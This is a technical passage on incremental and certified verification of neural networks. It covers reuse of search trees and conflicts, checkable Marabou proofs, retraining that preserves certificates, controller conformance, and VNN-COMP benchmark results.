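The first split, on r1, was the unhelpful one. It barely improved the bound, so the verifier had to split further on both sides. IVAN deletes this split, keeps the three-leaf subtree from one side and discards the two-leaf subtree from the other.

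### Which splits to keep

To decide which splits helped, IVAN compares the lower bound at a node with the bounds at its two children. The improvement is the smaller of the two gains:

I(n, r) = min(LB(left child) − LB(n), LB(right child) − LB(n)),

where r is the neuron split at node n. Suppose the bound at a node is −7 and its children have bounds of −6.5 and −1. The improvement is only 0.5, because the first child is almost as hard as its parent.

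IVAN removes each split whose improvement is no more than a threshold θ and replaces it with the subtree of the child whose bound is closest to the parent's, here the child with bound −6.5. That child is the most similar to the unsplit parent, so the splits that worked for it are likely to work for the parent too.

Some of the remaining leaves may fail on the changed network, and IVAN then has to split them further. The ordinary verifier already has a rule that gives each neuron a score H. IVAN combines it with H_obs, the neuron's average improvement over all the nodes where the old search split on it:

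new score = α·H + (1 − α)·(H_obs − θ).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the old rule keeps. The threshold θ matters a lot if IVAN only reorders. With θ = 0, reordering alone gave no speed-up on the network used for tuning, but the full method was still about 2.5 times as fast as a search from scratch.

### How far the weights can move

Ugare and colleagues prove a limit within which an old tree remains exactly as good as before. The theorem covers changes to the last layer only. Let δ be the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If

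δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η),

then the tree proves the specification for the new network exactly when it proves it for the old one. LB is the lowest margin that the tree guarantees on the old network, and C contains the coefficients with which the postcondition combines the outputs. The number η is the greatest length of any vector that the bounds allow the second-to-last layer to produce.

A change of size δ moves the last layer's output by at most δ·η, and so moves the margin by at most ‖C‖·δ·η. If this bound is no more than |LB|, a successful tree still succeeds and, by the same argument, a failed tree still fails.

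In the first section's example, y = h1 − h2 must be at least −0.4, and the proof splits on whether x1 ≥ x2. The lowest y in either case is 0, so LB = 0.4. The vector (h1, h2) has length at most 2, and C is 1, so the theorem allows a change of 0.4/2 = 0.2. This covers the change from h2 to 1.1·h2, but the bound is conservative, since the same tree proves the property up to 1.4·h2.

If the change is also small enough that every partial tree that failed in the old search would fail again, a new search with the same splitting rule will build the same tree. Reusing the old tree then saves only the bound computations at the inner nodes. A tree with n nodes has (n + 1)/2 leaves, so starting from the leaves makes verification at most twice as fast, and a larger speedup requires a smaller tree.

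### Tests of IVAN

Quantization changes all the layers, so the theorem does not apply to the main experiments. Ugare and colleagues quantized five image classifiers to 16-bit and 8-bit integers and checked local robustness. The table shows each method's total speedup over a search from scratch.

| Network (neurons) | Format | Reuse only | Reorder only | IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (512) | int16 | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 |
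| | int8 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional (9,508) | int16 | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 |
| | int8 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (4,852) | int16 | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 |
| | int8 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide (6,244) | int16 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 |
| | int8 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deep (6,756) | int16 | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 |
| | int8 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

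The paper gives a geometric mean speed-up of 2.4 for the image classifiers. The geometric mean of the last column is about 2.2, so the published figure is probably an average over something else, such as individual queries. Coarser rounding reduces the mean speed-up considerably, from about 2.9 for int16 to about 1.6 for int8.

Nearly all the gain comes from a few hard queries. On the fully connected MNIST network in int16, 86 queries needed a tree of at most five nodes, and IVAN cut their total time from 19 to 18 seconds. Another 12 queries needed larger trees, and their total time fell from 160 to 23 seconds. The largest speed-up, 43 times, was on one of these 12, where pruning shrank the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. IVAN also solved 13 queries that the ordinary search could not finish in time, and it never timed out on a query that the ordinary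 search proved.

For ACAS Xu, the verifier splits the ranges of the five inputs instead of splitting neurons, and IVAN stores those splits in the same kind of tree. The geometric mean speed-up was 3.8. In total time, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast on the int16 networks and 3.1 times as fast on the int8 ones.

Ugare and colleagues also tested how much a network can change before reusing the old tree slows verification down. When they randomly changed every weight by 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast as a search from scratch. At 10%, it was slower than a search from scratch on four of the five networks, running at 0.57 times the speed on the convolutional MNIST network. The verdicts remain sound in such cases, but the old splits no longer suit the network, so IVAN has to add more below them.

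### A second test, and the order of the leaves

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent test of IVAN on 1,445 queries about 15 quantized or pruned networks. IVAN was on average 1.59 to 3.59 times as fast as plain branch and bound, which agrees well with the original results. However, Zhang and colleagues chose each ε so that the old tree had a considerable number of nodes, and IVAN does best on such queries.

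In the same test, α,β-CROWN, which started from scratch on each network, was hardly faster than plain branch and bound on most of them. The test ran on a cloud server with 60 virtual processors, but α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor in the 2026 competition, so this comparison doesn't show that IVAN would beat it there.

Zhang and colleagues point out that IVAN ignores useful information in the old tree. If the changed network violates the specification, one counterexample settles the query, so it makes sense to start with the leaves most likely to contain one. Their tool, Olive, gives priority to leaves that are deep in the tree and had low bounds in the old search. Deep leaves have fewer unsplit neurons, so a counterexample found there is less likely to be spurious. One version of Olive always follows this order, and another also spends some time on lower-priority leaves in case the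 old tree is misleading.

Olive was much faster than IVAN on queries with counterexamples, in one case more than 400 times as fast. On true specifications it was about as fast as IVAN, because a proof has to cover every leaf, whatever the order. Olive did not always solve more queries, however. The published counts add up to 105 queries that IVAN solved and plain branch and bound missed, compared with 78 and 85 for the two versions of Olive.

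### Minimal cores for compressed networks

IVAN keeps whole paths through the tree, including splits that were irrelevant to the result. In MUC-G4, Li and Li extract only the part of each path that caused the contradiction. They write the query as a set of conditions, one of which is that the output violates the postcondition. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of these conditions that no input can meet all at once. The core is minimal if dropping any one condition makes the rest satisfiable.

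In the earlier network, where y = h1 − h2, suppose the solver is looking for a counterexample with y < −0.4. On one path, the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. Then h2 = 0, so y = h1, which is never negative, and the path contains no counterexample. This is true whether or not the first neuron is active, so the solver can rule out every path on which the second neuron is inactive. If it dropped the second neuron's phase as well, it would be back at the unsplit query, which its straight-line approximation of ReLU is too loose to settle.

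MUC-G4 shortens each dead end in this way as soon as it finds one, so the cores already speed up the search on the original network. When the network changes, it proceeds as follows:

1. If the old network had a counterexample, look first on the path where it was, since the compressed network may well fail in the same place.
2. Check the parts of the old search that were never finished.
3. Check each old core with the new weights. If it is still contradictory, skip every path that contains it.
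4. If it is not, search the paths that contain it.

The first step comes from earlier work. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same order for a solver based on Reluplex. In its example, the solver finds a new counterexample after one step.

The share of old cores that remain valid depends on the compression. On quantized ACAS Xu networks, at least 90% of the cores remained valid in every case, and all of them did in 17.4% of cases. On digit classifiers with a fifth of their connections removed, 80% or more remained valid in just under half of the cases, but fewer than 20% did in one in six cases.

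Li and Li attribute the difference to the neurons' phases (active or inactive). Rounding a weight from 1.24 to 1.2 changes the next neuron's input only slightly, so most neurons keep the same phase on a given input. Removing the connection changes the weight by the full 1.24 and can disrupt how neurons depend on one another. This explanation is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the networks themselves.

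On average, MUC-G4 was 14.1 times as fast as solving from scratch on ACAS Xu and 9.2 times as fast on the digits. These speedups are much larger than IVAN's, but Li and Li measured them only against a much weaker baseline, their own basic solver, which combines a logic solver with linear programming. They chose it so that no other verifier's search strategy would affect the results, and they concede that overall performance "may not be satisfactory". The largest digit classifier had 200 hidden neurons. On three of the pruned networks' queries, MUC-G4 was much slower than the basic solver, because the old cores could not guide the search.

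Pruning can remove neurons, and an old tree may then contain splits that no longer exist. This is one argument for cores, but pruning by setting weights to zero avoids the problem because it leaves the architecture unchanged. Zhang and colleagues pruned their networks this way, and IVAN was 1.59 to 2.92 times as fast as plain branch and bound on them.

### Conflicts that need no new proof

If the network stays the same and only the query changes, a verifier can sometimes skip a dead end it found in an earlier query without checking it again. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) work out when this is sound in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. They describe a query by a set X of inputs and a set Y of unwanted outputs, and the verifier looks for an input in X whose output is in Y. A conflict clause records a combination of neuron phases (active or inactive) that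 no such input can have. POSTECH's 2025 project page, *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification*, gives an example in which neuron 7 in layer 5 cannot be active if neuron 5 in layer 1 is active and neuron 1 in layer 3 is inactive.

A second query refines the first if it concerns the same network and both of its sets, X and Y, lie inside the first query's. Every conflict from the first query then holds for the second. The proof takes two lines:

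- Suppose an input satisfied the second query and had the forbidden phases.
- It would also lie in the first query's X, with its output in the first query's Y and the same phases, which the first search showed to be impossible.

In the small network, let y = h1 − 1.6·h2, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and let the unwanted outputs again be those below −0.4. The input (1, 0) gives y = −0.6, so the specification is false. Before finding this counterexample, the verifier may have recorded that "second neuron inactive" is a conflict. If x1 is then limited to at most 0.5, the verifier can reuse that conflict to skip the inactive case and only has to bound the active one, where y = −0.6·x1 + 2.6·x2. This is never below −0.3, so the narrower specification is true.

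A conflict can stop holding when the weights change or the region widens. On the original network, y = h1 − h2, "second neuron active" is a conflict because y then equals 2·x2, which is never negative on the original region. If the weight on h2 rises to 1.6, the input (1, 0) activates the second neuron and gives y = −0.6. With the original weights but x2 allowed to go down to −0.5, the input (0.5, −0.5) also activates it and gives y = −1. In either case, a verifier that relied on the old conflict would miss a real counterexample.

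Under the refinement rule, inherited conflicts help only if the first search found a counterexample or ran out of time. If it ended in a proof, any refinement of the query also holds and needs no further work.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou. At each node, after the usual bounding, Marabou passes the phases fixed so far to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all be true at once. If the fixed phases include every phase in a conflict, Marabou abandons the branch. If they include all but one, the remaining neuron must be in the phase opposite to the one in the conflict, which tightens the bounds without a split.

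### Three uses on one network

The first use is finding the largest ε at which a network is robust around an image. A binary search might find a counterexample at ε = 0.08, prove robustness at 0.04 and then try 0.06. The query at 0.06 can reuse conflicts from 0.08, because the region at 0.08 contains the region at 0.06, but it can't reuse those from 0.04, where the region is smaller. Elsaleh and colleagues tried this on 1,000 MNIST images and a network with two layers of 256 neurons. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Marabou determined the largest ε to within 0.001 for 185 images instead of 160, so most images remained unsolved either way.

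The second use is in splitting queries that the verifier can't finish in the time allowed. The verifier cuts the input region in half and tries each half separately. Each half is a refinement of the whole, so conflicts learned on the whole region still apply. The test queries came from training a neural certificate, a second network meant to show that a docking controller brings a spacecraft to its target and avoids unsafe states. Of 680 queries, 491 needed splitting. Reusing conflicts cut the average time for these from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92, and Marabou solved all 491, compared with 489 without reuse.

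In this test, inherited conflicts nearly halved the running time, although they pruned a branch or fixed a neuron's phase only 1.7 times per query on average. This may be because a conflict that applies near the top of the tree can remove a large part of the search.

The third use is explaining a classification by finding a small set of pixels that guarantees it, whatever values the other pixels take. The verifier lets a group of pixels vary and checks whether the class can change. If it can, or if the check times out, the next query fixes some of those pixels again. This refines the previous query, so the conflicts carry over. If the check proves that the class cannot change, the next query lets different pixels vary, and the conflicts no longer carry over.

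Of 1,000 traffic sign images, only 70 produced conflicts that a later query could reuse. For those 70, the average explanation shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, about half a percent. In the first 20 seconds, recording the conflicts sometimes slowed the search slightly. After that, explanations tended to shrink faster than without conflicts.

The gains are modest partly because Elsaleh and colleagues record every phase on the path to a dead end, including irrelevant ones. A conflict of ten phases applies only to branches that contain at least nine of them. Minimal conflicts, like Li and Li's cores, would apply more often but take time to compute. POSTECH researchers plan to store shortened conflicts in a database for later searches, but in October 2025 they were still working on an efficient way to shorten them.

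### What each method has to prove again

| Method | What may change | What it reuses | What it must prove again |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVAN | The weights | Useful splits and their measured improvements | The bound at every leaf |
| MUC-G4 | The weights, and which connections and neurons exist | Minimal cores | Every core it relies on, and all paths that no valid core rules out |
| Learned conflicts | The query, if it only becomes narrower | Impossible combinations of phases | Nothing about the old conflicts, only the branches they leave open |

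IVAN uses the old search only to guide the new one, so it works after any change of weights but must run the bounding step at least once per leaf. Learned conflicts save the whole computation for a branch, but they hold only for one network and one region, and retraining a single weight can make them false. MUC-G4 falls between the two because it treats old conflicts as candidates and checks them before use.

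A verifier can also reuse old splits when only the query changes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), which builds on IVAN, starts each new query about the same network from the leaves of the previous search tree. The verifier has to bound those leaves again, but the new query doesn't have to be narrower than the old one.

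## Certificates that are checked independently or kept valid through retraining

Reusing learned conflicts saves time because the verifier doesn't prove them again, so a false conflict from one search would carry over into the next. Relying on a verifier's "proved" verdict carries a similar risk. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but there is no such test for a "proved" verdict. That verdict depends on a large program that does long sequences of rounded calculations, and Zhou and colleagues found three leading verifiers "proving" false specifications.

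A verifier can output a proof that a much smaller program can check. This catches the verifier's mistakes, but it doesn't help if the network in the proof differs from the one that runs.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most proofs ignore rounding in the deployed network, whose output depends on the precision and order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer does the subtraction first. The order can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

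Some verifiers round their bounds outwards so that the bounds contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that such bounds may still miss the deployed network's output. Interval bounds are safe if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the deployed network, but often nobody knows that order. Verifying with exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the network still runs with rounded numbers.

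Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on networks designed to be sensitive to these details, and none was sound for the networks as deployed. Three of the eight also failed an older test that exploits errors in the verifier's own arithmetic. Because the networks were artificial, the results don't show how often rounding overturns a proof about an ordinary network. The danger is greatest when the network comes from someone who may want to hide its behaviour.

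An alternative is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general-purpose software verifiers don't scale to large networks, so people return to models that assume exact arithmetic or to plain testing. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses the problem. Developers could also run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

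### A contradiction at every leaf

A version of Marabou was apparently the first neural network verifier to produce checkable proofs; Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, knew of no earlier one. The proof is a tree that branches where the search did, and each leaf holds a short certificate that its case contains no counterexample.

In the two-input example, a counterexample would need y < −0.5. The tree has one fork, on the second neuron.

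- **Active:** y = 2·x2, so a counterexample needs 2·x2 < −0.5. The input bound is x2 ≥ 0, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2·x2 ≥ 0, a contradiction.
- **Inactive:** y = x1 + x2, so a counterexample needs x1 + x2 < −0.5. Adding the bounds x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0, each multiplied by 1, gives x1 + x2 ≥ 0, again a contradiction.

The certificate consists of the multipliers, which are 2 for the first leaf and 1 and 1 for the second. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. A solver may need a long time to find them, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition.

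Marabou stores the certificate in a slightly different form. It writes the conditions as equations with zero on the right, plus a lower and an upper bound for each variable. For the active case the equations are

x1 + x2 − h1 = 0

x1 − x2 − h2 = 0

h1 − h2 − y = 0.

The certificate has one multiplier per equation, here −1, 1 and −1. The weighted sum of the equations is y − 2·x2 = 0. But y is at most −0.5 and x2 is at least 0, so the left side is at most −0.5 and can't equal 0. Marabou needs almost no extra computation to get these multipliers, because its simplex solver already combines the same equations during the search and only has to record how it combined them.

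A single search can tighten bounds thousands of times, and recording every step would use too much memory. Marabou therefore keeps only two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Some deductions use the ReLU and don't follow from linear equations. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Marabou adds these deductions to the tree as lemmas, each with its own proof.

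The checker examines the tree's forks and leaves, and also confirms that the tree starts from the right query and that each lemma follows a permitted rule. It never has to divide, which makes rounding errors less likely.

Isac and colleagues tested proof checking on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou proved 113. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, 77 of which failed the check. A slower and more exact solver, cvc5, then confirmed each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, which showed that Marabou's verdicts were right and the errors were only in its proof records. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average.

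The researchers got that low figure with several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods switched off, because those methods couldn't yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so the proof doesn't cover that step. Two years later, *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still described proof production as compatible with only some of the tool's features. *PICID* (2025) builds the repair step into the process. Marabou tests each list of multipliers before writing it down and, if the test fails, marks the case for an external solver, which either corrects the proof or exposes a real error.

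### Checking the checker

The 2022 checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with a checker they had proved correct. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so their proof applies to the code that runs. The new checker also computes with exact numbers.

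Their theorem is that if the checker accepts a proof tree for a query, the query has no solution. The proof works upwards from the leaves. At a leaf, valid multipliers rule out a solution. At a fork, any solution of the parent case would also solve one of the two child cases, so if neither child has a solution, the parent has none. This needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that valid multipliers imply there is no solution. The harder half, that such multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, matters for Marabou, which has to find them.

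The theorem starts from the equations and bounds at the root of the tree. It doesn't show that they match the network file or the specification a person wrote, so users still have to trust the translation into equations and bounds.

The researchers ran the checker on 456 proofs about two small networks, a vehicle collision predictor with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32. It accepted all of them. These are the average times in seconds:

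| Benchmark | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Verified checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision predictor | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot controller | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

The verified checker took 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the search it was checking, and about 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this to exact arithmetic and simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow. They left out proofs larger than 5 megabytes and switched off the ReLU lemmas, so harder queries would test the checker more severely. A checker of this kind could eventually remove Vehicle's need to trust Marabou.

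### Removing unused lemmas

Proofs can also become too large to store. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends heavily on the number of splits. A better format can't be expected to keep proofs small for every query. If every true specification had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, and whether they are equal is a major open question.

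Many proofs are still much longer than they need to be, because Marabou records each lemma as soon as it derives it, whether or not the proof needs it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that removes the unneeded lemmas in two stages. When a leaf closes, the program traces which bounds the contradiction uses, which lemmas produced those bounds, and which earlier lemmas those depended on. It deletes the other lemmas once the search leaves that part of the tree.

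The next stage drops unnecessary lemmas by using slack, the amount by which the combined equation misses zero. In the active case above, the slack is 0.5. If the bound x2 ≥ 0 had come from a lemma, and Marabou had only the bound x2 ≥ −0.1 without it, the left side could reach −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. This is still negative, so the lemma is unnecessary. The program drops the lemmas with the smallest effect first and stops before the left side could reach zero. A variant first drops lemmas that depend on many others, because those others may then become unnecessary too.

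Across six benchmarks, this variant made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and checking 30% to 88% faster. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time, although on some benchmarks the total barely changed. On ACAS Xu, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to 53,000, and checking time fell from 66 to 8 seconds.

The memory savings matter more than the shorter checking times. With 16 gigabytes, the old version solved 123 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. With only the first stage, Marabou solved 151 and never ran out of memory, though the other 29 queries reached the five-hour limit. Adding the second stage made the proofs smaller, but Marabou then solved only 148 or 140 queries, depending on the variant. The first stage alone is therefore the best choice when the main goal is to solve as many queries as possible.

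Checkable proofs still take a lot of computation. Isac and colleagues used every yearly competition benchmark on which the proof-producing Marabou scaled reasonably well, and the networks they describe have at most 1,750 ReLUs.

### Retraining around a certificate

Even a checked proof applies only to particular weights. FANC and IVAN address this after the weights have changed. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) instead uses the certificate during retraining to steer the new weights towards values for which the property still holds.

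Their certificate gives a range for each neuron, and it is valid under the same layer-by-layer condition that Cheng and Yan check on an updated network. The retraining method has four parts:

1. Pick a few random inputs, usually five or ten, from the region that each certificate covers. Label them with the old network's answers and add them to the new training data.
2. During training, add a penalty whenever an input from such a region pushes a neuron outside its certified range.
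3. Check the certificate on the retrained network. If it no longer holds, try to verify the property again and store the new certificate.
4. If that fails too, adjust individual neurons until the old certificate holds.

The last part is simple arithmetic. Suppose a neuron's certified range is [0, 2], and after retraining its weighted inputs add up to between 0.3 and 1.5. Any bias from −0.3 to 0.5 keeps the neuron within its range, and the method picks the middle value, 0.1. If the weighted inputs vary by more than the width of the range, no bias works, and the method then tries to widen the range as far as the property permits.

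Pham and Sun tested this on four tasks. They took 42 ACAS Xu networks that satisfy property 3 (turn when the intruder is ahead and approaching) and retrained them on situations from property 10, where the right advice is to do nothing. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained classifiers on half of the classes, then added neurons and taught the classifiers the other half. The properties for these two tasks were local robustness around 25 images, with ε = 0.01 for MNIST and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The fourth task used an income predictor whose answer must not depend on gender.

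Each cell shows how many properties survived, followed by the accuracy after retraining:

| Task | Ordinary retraining | With certificates | Ordinary, plus 20% of old data | With certificates, plus 20% of old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 37 of 42; 89.3% | 42; 89.4% | 42; 90.8% | 42; 90.7% |
| MNIST | 0 of 25; 46.9% | 25; 74.7% | 23; 93.0% | 25; 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 of 25; 37.0% | 25; 33.0% | 4; 46.8% | 25; 39.8% |
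| Income | 10 of 10; 81.9% | 10; 82.6% | 10; 84.1% | 10; 84.1% |

Every property still held after retraining, which took only slightly longer. On CIFAR-10, though, keeping the 25 properties lowered accuracy by seven percentage points when some old data was available. After four rounds of retraining, with two new classes each time, accuracy was 12 points lower than with ordinary retraining (33.8% against 45.8%), but ordinary retraining had kept only 8 of the 25 properties.

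The first part of the method, adding the sampled inputs and verifying again, preserved all but one of the 102 properties without any penalty or adjustment of neurons. The exception was on an ACAS Xu network, the only case in which the full method had to adjust neurons, and that network's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%. The method therefore mostly preserves the property rather than the original certificate, and it still needs a verifier that can handle the retrained network. The largest network tested had a few thousand neurons, and the values of ε were tiny.

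A preserved certificate also guarantees nothing about inputs outside its region. In one test, an MNIST network learned the digits two at a time without data from earlier rounds, and its certificates covered only images of 0 and 1. After the last round, all 25 properties still held. The network recognised most 0s and 1s and nearly all 8s and 9s, but it misclassified every image of the digits 2 to 7.

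### Comparing two controllers in a loop

For a controller, the property worth preserving usually concerns the whole closed loop. Suppose someone retrains a controller that was proved to keep a system safe. Even if the new controller's commands never differ from the old one's by more than ε on the same input, the two closed loops drift apart, because after one step they are in different states and the controllers receive different inputs.

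Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, therefore compare the controllers on different inputs. Controllers K1 and K2 are (L, ε)-conformant if, for all inputs x1 and x2 in a region,

‖K1(x1) − K2(x2)‖ ≤ L·‖x1 − x2‖ + ε,

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. To check this, they merge both networks into one that outputs the two distances, and an ordinary verifier looks for a violation.

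For a system that moves from state x to A·x + B·u under command u, the distance d between the two versions then obeys

d_(k+1) ≤ h·d_k + ‖B‖·ε, with h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖·L.

Starting from the same state, this adds up to

d_k ≤ ‖B‖·ε·(h^k − 1)/(h − 1).

If h is below 1, the bound levels off. If h is above 1, it grows exponentially.

The test system is a rocket that must land softly. Its state is its height and speed, and a network chooses the thrust. The researchers trained five such networks, with two to six hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, and compared them in pairs. Finding a violation usually took seconds, and proving conformance took longer. The training runs started at speeds between 40 and 55, but the comparison covered only speeds from 0 to 40, so it left out most of the starting points.

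For the rocket, ‖A‖ = 1.001 and ‖B‖ = 0.1. With L = 1 and ε = 2, h is 1.101, and the bound is 3.2 after ten steps. After 100 steps, it is about 30,000, though the rocket starts at a height of only 60. The measured differences were always smaller than the bound. The researchers also tried a variant with ‖A‖ = 0.801, for which the bound never exceeds about 2. They chose that variant to make h small, but it is unrealistic because it multiplies the rocket's height by 0.8 at every step.

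The bound is loose because it ignores the controller's corrections. The cart from the ACAS Xu section moves from x to x + u, with u = −0.5·x. If a second cart's controller always outputs 0.01 more, the two carts never end up more than 0.02 apart, because both controllers keep pulling them towards the centre. The formula treats L = 0.5 as a force that could push the carts apart, so h = 1.5 and the bound after ten steps is 1.13.

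Reusing a safety proof would require the old system to stay further from every unsafe state than the bound on d. Habeeb and colleagues propose reusing proofs this way but don't do it. For the rocket, a proof covering ten steps would need a margin of more than 3.2. With a step length of 0.001, ten steps cover only 0.01 time units of flight.

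## VNN-COMP: the size of network and kind of property that can be verified

A verifier has to finish a proof before anyone can check or reuse the certificate. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition that produced several of the earlier results, is the best public record of what verifiers can finish. It covers single passes through a network, while the ARCH competition covers closed loops.

### How the competition works

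Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related tasks with time limits. The time limits in a benchmark should total no more than six hours, so a benchmark with 18 tasks can allow 20 minutes for each, while one with 200 allows less than two minutes. The organisers run all the tools on Amazon's cloud. Each team chooses one of three machines that cost the same, and in 2026 ten of the 13 tools ran on the one whose graphics processor has 24 gigabytes of memory.

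A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150, and an unanswered task scores zero. Speed doesn't affect the score within the time limit. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 tasks the same weight as one of 1,080.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, each of which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

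Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the July 2026 competition. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks, and the extended track had 6 benchmarks with 245 tasks. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the regular track. It solved 94% of the tasks, Vibecheck 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, a newcomer, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly from known techniques.

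The 94% depends partly on the mix of benchmarks. Almost a third of the tasks belong to a single benchmark about a tiny sentence classifier, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without that benchmark, its share is 91%. Other benchmarks lower the figure, because their designers removed tasks that a simple method could already prove. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, still solved 46%.

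### Wrong answers and unchecked ones

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate had 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58, most of them on the sentence classifier. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark with planted counterexamples. It solved 59 of the 60 tasks there but finished behind Vibecheck, which solved 53 with no wrong answers.

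Rounding makes some verdicts ambiguous. A counterexample that misses the required output by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't count as evidence against a tool that reported a proof. On a cruise control benchmark with 50 tasks, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. That makes 51, so at least one specification counted as both true and false.

A larger weakness is that the competition accepts a "proved" verdict unless some tool produces a counterexample. SobolBox only samples the network and searches near the extremes, and its developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still accepted 204 of them as correct.

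The same problem affects the most surprising result of 2026. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 tasks about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT may use a better method, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs, which would settle cases like this, as a long-term requirement for the competition.

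### What the winner could prove

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on twelve of the regular benchmarks. "True" means it reported a proof, and "false" means it found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | True | False | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, drone controller | 275 | 6 | Stability for all states in a given band | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Cersyve, control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A safety certificate holds in the whole state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
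| safeNLP, sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Same class throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | A logic formula has no solution | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Predicted settings respect physical limits within a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
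| Traffic signs, mostly ±1 weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | The generated picture shows a car at the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | Same class when one, several or all input values change | 18 | 0 | 0 |

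The largest network, VGG-16, is 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, and α,β-CROWN proved every specification about it. Each specification concerns limited changes to a single photograph. If few neurons can switch between active and inactive under those changes, the rest of the network behaves like a fixed linear function, however large it is.

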